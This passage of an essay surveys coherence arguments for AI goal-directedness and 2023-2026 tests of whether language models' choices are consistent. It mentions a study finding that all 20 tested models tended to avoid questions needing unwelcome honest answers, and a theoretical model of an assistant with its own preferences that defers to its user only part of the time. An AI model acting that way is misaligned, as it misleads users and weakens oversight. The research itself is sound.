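As in Afriat's theorem, the result rules anything out only because it excludes constant utility functions. The test is also lenient. A robot that leaves the cellar for the kitchen but otherwise stays put passes, because we can assign the kitchen and the hall a value of 1 and the cellar 0. Wentworth shows that a policy fails only if its conflicting choices link all the final states together. If the agent can also value what happens along the way, every policy passes again, because we can reward each step it takes heavily enough to outweigh whatever comes later.

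Wentworth concludes that coherence concerns utility over "some specific stuff", and that it is a substantive constraint when an agent acts now to affect something far off. The theorem involves no trades or money pumps, so the complaint that nobody will try to exploit an AI does not apply to it. But it does not show that an AI will care about final states. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asked why we should expect a superintelligence to have a utility function of this restricted kind. Shah had made much the same point to someone who suggested looking only at states of the world. He said that once there is a reason to expect preferences over states, he already agrees that the system will be goal-directed.

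A recent mathematical account of agency has the same problem. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) study when a group of AI systems acts as a single agent. They count part of a causal model as an agent if it responds rationally to some utility function. But every part responds rationally to a constant utility function, so if any utility function is allowed, every part is an agent. They write that describing something this way makes no false predictions, but "it also does not make any non-vacuous predictions".

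They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behavior would differ if some other part of the world worked differently. Suppose a warehouse robot learns in training to take the left door because its charger is behind it. It qualifies if training with the charger behind the right door would have taught it to take the right door, whereas a machine that twitches regardless of the consequences doesn't qualify. The definition still includes machines that react erratically to changes, because a constant utility function fits erratic behavior too. To get a real prediction, we also have to say what the utility depends on, and Jørgensen and colleagues usually make it depend on a single variable.

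### Pressure toward coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the different objection that even if coherence rules out no behavior, it could make some behavior much more likely. Grace also argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so an observer can't show that it is coherent just by inventing a utility function for it.

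In Grace's example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 and gets less than the original $5 membership offered. Some utility function fits these choices, perhaps one that values agreeing to offers. But if the program wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and more consistent competitors may do better.

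Grace expects such changes to make an agent more goal-directed. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls will more likely settle on twelve than develop a taste for one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and get more of what it already wanted. Grace does not claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

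Richard Ngo, who had judged Shah "broadly correct" in 2019, replied that Grace had not explained what an agent's real preferences are. Grace comes closest in a footnote, which again defines a preference by behavior, as something that tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points run out. People also die if they take too much damage, but that does not mean they have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a proof that doctors should act as if patients had health points would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but said it would be a poor guide for anyone designing an artificial liver.

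Shah replied that if an agent already cares about fairly simple things, Grace's argument works and coherence can turn weak goals into strong ones. But he doubted the earlier step from being intelligent to having even weak goals, and questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything. Grace largely agreed. In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger said that many readers take "imply" to mean "make likely" and suggested replacing it with "entail" in Shah's title, which now uses that word.

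An observer who sees only the three purchases in the gym example cannot tell whether the program has conflicting aims or simply prefers accepting offers. To find out, the observer would have to offer the same memberships again in other combinations, or look inside the program.

### Agents that cannot compare some options

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks the first step of the coherence argument. Thornley goes through the results that people usually cite, including the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, and argues that none of them states that an agent must act like an expected utility maximizer or else risk following a dominated strategy.

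The main gap is completeness, the assumption that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Oslo and a job in Lisbon. If it were exactly indifferent, cutting the Lisbon salary by €100 would make it prefer Oslo. An agent with incomplete preferences may still have no preference between the two jobs after the cut, even though it prefers the full Lisbon salary to the reduced one.

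Yudkowsky replied that a trader can exploit such an agent. The trader first offers Oslo in exchange for Lisbon, then offers Lisbon at the lower salary in exchange for Oslo. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both and end up €100 poorer. Yudkowsky said this argument forms a coherence theorem when combined with the complete class theorem, which shows that an agent with complete and transitive preferences avoids dominated strategies only by maximizing expected utility.

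Thornley's defense is a simple rule that the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it turned down earlier. Once it has given up Lisbon at the full salary, it refuses Lisbon at the lower one and keeps Oslo. The rule never forces it to act against a preference. However, Thornley agreed that to be immune to every such pump, the agent must also know which trades are coming and reason backward from them.

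Yudkowsky asked for a concrete case of behavior that is incoherent but not dominated. The job example can provide one if three copies of the agent each get a single offer. The first chooses Oslo over Lisbon at the full salary, the second chooses Lisbon at the lower salary over Oslo, and the third chooses Lisbon at the full salary over Lisbon at the lower one. These choices form a cycle, so they don't fit any utility function that ranks the better-paid Lisbon job above the worse-paid one. Yet no copy took a job it considers worse than the one it refused.

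Taken together, the first two copies still lose €100. They end up with Oslo and the worse-paid Lisbon job, but if each had made the other choice, they would have had Oslo and Lisbon at full salary. The rule protects each copy from a trader but does not coordinate their choices. Designers could avoid the loss by deciding in advance how all copies should choose, though that would remove some of the incompleteness.

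Thornley thinks the question matters in practice because agents with incomplete preferences might be easier to shut down. If coherence arguments showed that every capable agent ends up with complete preferences, designing capable agents with incomplete ones would be unlikely to work.

### Training that grades outcomes

In a recent exchange under Shah's essay, a critic argued that Shah had missed the practical point. In reinforcement learning, developers reward an AI system for good results, and a system that falls for money pumps or otherwise goes in circles gets worse results. Training would therefore remove a preference for histories full of circular trades, even though an agent with that preference is conceivable. The critic thought the same was true of animals, which mostly behave as if they rank what they want.

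Another commenter answered that this is the extra premise Shah had asked for. The case for danger needs a reason to think the AI cares about outcomes, and then an argument that a capable agent of that kind will seek power. Training an AI on outcomes is a good reason to think it cares about them, and developers already do this. The commenter also expects powerful AI to care almost entirely about outcomes, but sees no proof that it must, and thinks the possibility that it won't is important for making AI safe.

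When Shah wrote the essay, he doubted that reinforcement learning with large neural networks would lead to very capable AI. He later thought this more likely and became more inclined to expect powerful systems to be goal-directed, though he thought it unclear whether such training produces goals.

The strength of the training argument depends on what the developers reward. A delivery robot rewarded for speed loses points for driving in circles. But if the developers reward it only for delivering the parcel by the end of the day, it can circle the block all morning and still get full marks. Training then does not directly favor one route over another, so a preference for a particular history of driving could survive.

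## 2023 to 2026: testing language models' choices for consistency

Shah's argument is about an AI that we know nothing about except that it is intelligent. With an actual language model, researchers can decide in advance what counts as the same option and then offer it on as many menus as they like. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, were the first to do this with an economist's budget test. They tested GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at the time and is now several generations old.

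### GPT-3.5 with 100 points to spend

In each run, the model received 25 budgets of 100 points to divide between two goods, with new random prices each time. The researchers used four pairs of goods: two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people in the United States.

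| | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 runs with no GARP violation, out of 100 | 95 | 89 | 81 | 92 |
| Mean CCEI, people | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5, list of 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

On the original task, GPT-3.5 scored higher than people in every version. With the budgets used, 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP, so the test was demanding.

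Even a demanding test cannot distinguish careful choice from a simple rule, and GPT-3.5 may have followed such a rule. When Chen and colleagues fitted standard formulas to the choices, GPT-3.5 had nearly the same preferences for all four pairs of goods. It came close to maximizing √x + √y, where x and y are the two quantities. Maximizing that sum means dividing the points in proportion to how much of each good a point buys. If a point buys two units of meat or one of tomatoes, two thirds of the points go to meat. The prompt gave prices as units per point, so a program that split the points in the ratio of those two numbers would have made nearly the same choices. People's preferences varied much more between pairs. They put a weight of about 0.74 on their own money against a stranger's, while GPT-3.5 put 0.51 on its own money and 0.50 on meat against tomatoes.

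The high scores depended on how the choices were presented. When the researchers gave prices as points per unit, which leaves every budget unchanged, the mean CCEI fell to between 0.698 and 0.901. It fell to between 0.780 and 0.908 when the model had to pick one of 11 bundles on the budget line instead of naming its own. People's scores fell too, but by less. Other changes had little effect, including more randomness in the model's output and an instruction to act as a young child.

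Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 relied on patterns from its training text when the task was presented in an unfamiliar way. Phrases like "50-50 split" are common in writing about dividing things, so the model may have favored even splits. When it chose from a list of options, the phrase "all or nothing" may have led it to pick the first or last one. But these patterns lower the consistency score only if the model applies them inconsistently, because any fixed split of the points, even all of them on one good, satisfies GARP.

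### Roles, moral questions and reasoning

Few researchers have repeated the budget test on newer models. Andrews reviewed the evidence in August 2026 and lists only two other GARP tests of language models. Andrews knows of no study that has applied Echenique and Saito's stricter test for subjective expected utility to them.

In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) gave GPT roles such as biotechnology expert or economist and found that its choices satisfied GARP less often. The choices made within a role must have conflicted with each other. Unusual tastes cannot explain the drop, because GARP allows any tastes.

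The other study replaced goods with moral opinions. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) asked 39 models how far they agreed, on a scale from 0 to 5, with five statements, for example that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, the models had to choose one of 100 sets of answers. All 100 obeyed a constraint that worked like a budget, so agreeing more with one statement could require agreeing less with another. Since the best answer to a moral question is not always the highest number, Seror also allowed negative prices, which let several answers rise together.

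None of the models satisfied GARP exactly. That is weak evidence against them, because the 100 options were a random sample and may have left out the answer a consistent model would have chosen. Seror therefore compared each model with simulated random choosers given the same lists. Seven models were more consistent than 95 percent of the random choosers. If all 39 had answered at random, about two would have done this well. The seven included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but also a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, so passing did not require a large model. All seven had estimated ideal answers between 2.2 and 3.06, near the middle of the scale. A model that picked the most neutral option on each list would produce much the same results.

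A later test used a weaker condition than GARP, and some sets of choices still failed it. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models chose between moral principles in short stories of varying severity, presented in two orders. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking of the principles. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting. When the model also had to pick the higher-ranked principle at least nine times out of ten, only eight of the 60 sets passed.

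Reasoning before answering seems to make language models' choices more consistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models from several families on the four axioms behind expected utility. These require that preferences be complete, that they not be circular, that tiny changes in probability cause no sudden reversals, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery not change which of them is better. Models obeyed the axioms more often when they wrote out their reasoning first, and often failed basic requirements when they didn't.

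Tak and colleagues then looked closely at Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. When offered a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, it nearly always took whichever paid more on average. But it strongly preferred a known 50-50 chance to unknown odds, which subjective expected utility rules out unless the model has reason to think the unknown odds are worse. When prompted to act afraid, it refused almost every gamble.

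### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) made the best-known case that language models choose consistently. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent, and checked whether one utility function could fit all the answers. The fit was better for more capable models. However, the choices were hypothetical, so the test measured stated preferences.

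In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to do the task they picked, so that their choices had consequences. For instance, a model might choose which of two questions to answer and then have to answer it. They measured incoherence as the chance that three randomly selected options form a cycle, and found that this chance fell as capability rose. The models also shared some preferences that their developers are unlikely to have wanted. All 20 tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

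Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that coherent values should also carry over to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. For a city cleaning up its river, for example, the versions might run from a filthy river to one safe to drink from. They then had models choose between every version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model passes a comparison if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. The table gives the pass rates for some of the models.

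| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The average over all 16 model configurations was 59.5 percent. Reasoning helped every size of GPT-5.4. The largest size was not the most coherent, and it did no better than Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (60 percent). But when Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to choose between two versions of the same outcome, the models picked the better one 97 percent of the time.

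The two measures can give different results and both be correct. Suppose a model chooses the clean river over some other outcome 100 percent of the time, and the even cleaner river over that same outcome 95 percent of the time. It fails the comparison, but it still usually prefers both rivers to the other outcome, so its choices contain no cycle and fit a single ranking. A drop in the choice rate creates a cycle only if the rate falls below 50 percent. Larger models could therefore produce fewer cycles while still failing comparisons like this one.

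A model that never chose the river, however clean it was, would also pass the stricter measure, because its choice rate would never fall. This is the same problem as with the constant utility function, and it may have helped Opus 4.6, whose choice rates stayed nearly flat, on average, from the worst version to the best. With reasoning on, only 58 percent of its comparisons showed a statistically clear rise, compared with 77 percent for the average model.

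### Same options, different presentation

Newer models still react to how a choice is presented. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models investments described by their expected return and risk. The models almost never chose in circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, or picked an investment that was worse in every respect. But reordering the investments, or adding a third that was clearly worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model favored one of them. These shifts changed the model's choice only when two investments were close in value.

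*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) reports larger shifts when the shopping situation changed. Twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose between a standard and a premium version of a product. Some prompts presented the purchase as a pleasure, for instance by saying that the buyer had earned a small reward, and others presented it as routine. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested pleasure. Larger models and models that reasoned before choosing were not reliably more consistent.

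This need not be inconsistent, since fancy jam as a treat and fancy jam as a replacement for an empty jar may count as different options. The results of another prompt are harder to reconcile with consistent preferences. Models chose the premium version 36 percent more often when the buyer paid with a gift card than when the buyer paid from a bank account, although the buyer could keep any unspent balance either way.

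### Training a model to be consistent

Andrews proposes turning the budget test into a training tool. A developer would give a model a role and a series of budgets, compute the CCEI of its answers, and use 1 − CCEI as a penalty. The developer could report the penalty as a score or train the model to reduce it. The test needs no correct answers, because it only compares the model's answers with each other. A computer can generate as many budgets as the developer wants, with settings from grocery shopping to retirement savings.

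The proposal fixes in advance which differences between choices matter. The role stays the same within each batch of budgets, since a student and a retired banker have no reason to buy the same things. Different descriptions of one budget count as the same problem, so any conflict between them adds to the penalty. This is stricter than the test by Chen and colleagues, which scored each wording separately. A model that bought only meat under one wording and only tomatoes under the other would have had a perfect score both times, whereas pooling the answers reveals the conflict.

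Andrews suggests that the penalty would have a larger effect in settings with more than two goods and a few dozen budgets. More budgets would make the test harder to pass, but more goods could make it easier, as Crawford and Tian showed for random choosers.

A model can have a low penalty whether or not its preferences are good. A shopping assistant that always buys whatever earns its maker the largest commission could avoid the penalty altogether. Andrews points out that a coherent model has well-defined beliefs and a well-defined utility function, but both "could be terrible", so developers would still need other training signals. Buchanan and Foster show that developers can choose the preference. They trained an open model to preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices matched the targets closely.

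### Whose preferences the choices reveal

A consistency test does not check whether an AI that shops for someone follows that person's preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes one way to check this. The researchers asked models for their beliefs and estimated a utility function from their choices, which let them distinguish bad decisions caused by mistaken beliefs from those caused by the wrong preferences. The method describes only what a model does. The models fell short of maximizing expected utility.

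Two papers in economic theory examine how much an analyst could learn from an AI's choices even if they were perfectly consistent. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, study an AI that has a fixed ranking but may misread the menu. Suppose a user likes Thai food best, then pizza, then sushi. Their assistant recommends Thai food whenever it is available and pizza otherwise, but it fails to recognize sushi and suggests pizza even when sushi is the only option. Whenever at least two of the three are available, the recommendation matches what the user would have picked, but the recommendations do not reveal where the assistant ranks sushi. If it ranks sushi first, an assistant that learned to recognize sushi would recommend it whenever it was available.

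Kops and Tsakas prove that recommendations reveal the whole ranking if the AI treats one menu as contained in another exactly when it is. The assistant fails this condition because it treats a sushi-only menu and a pizza-only menu as the same. An outsider can detect the failure because the two menus get the same recommendation.

Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, distinguishes alignment, whether the AI shares the user's preferences, from compliance, how often it defers to them. An assistant with different preferences that always defers makes the same choices as one that shares the user's preferences. If both deferred less often, only the assistant with different preferences would start choosing things the user doesn't want.

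If an AI assistant has its own preferences and defers to the user only some of the time, its choices can reveal this. In Suleymanov's model, the user and the AI each choose at random, with probabilities in proportion to fixed weights. Suppose the user's weights are 3 for the train, 1 for the bus and 1 for a taxi, the assistant's are 1, 1 and 8, and the assistant defers half the time. If only the train and the bus are running, the assistant picks them in a ratio of 5 to 3. Once taxis are available, it picks the train 35 percent of the time and the bus 15 percent, a ratio of 7 to 3. The ratio changes because the assistant's own weights now lead it mostly to the taxi, so most of its train and bus choices follow the user's weights. A chooser with a single set of weights would pick the train and the bus in the same ratio whether or not taxis were available.

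An analyst who also knows how the user chooses can calculate the assistant's own weights and how often it defers from this change. An analyst who sees only the assistant's choices can usually recover both sets of weights if there are at least four options, but cannot tell which set is the user's. An assistant that follows the user 70 percent of the time looks the same as one that follows them 30 percent of the time with the two sets of weights swapped.

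Neither paper tests a real AI system, and Suleymanov's method would be hard to apply to one. Buchanan and Foster found that adding an inferior investment could change how strongly a model favored one of the others. In Suleymanov's model, such a change would mean that the AI has preferences of its own, but in a real language model it may come only from the way the options are presented.
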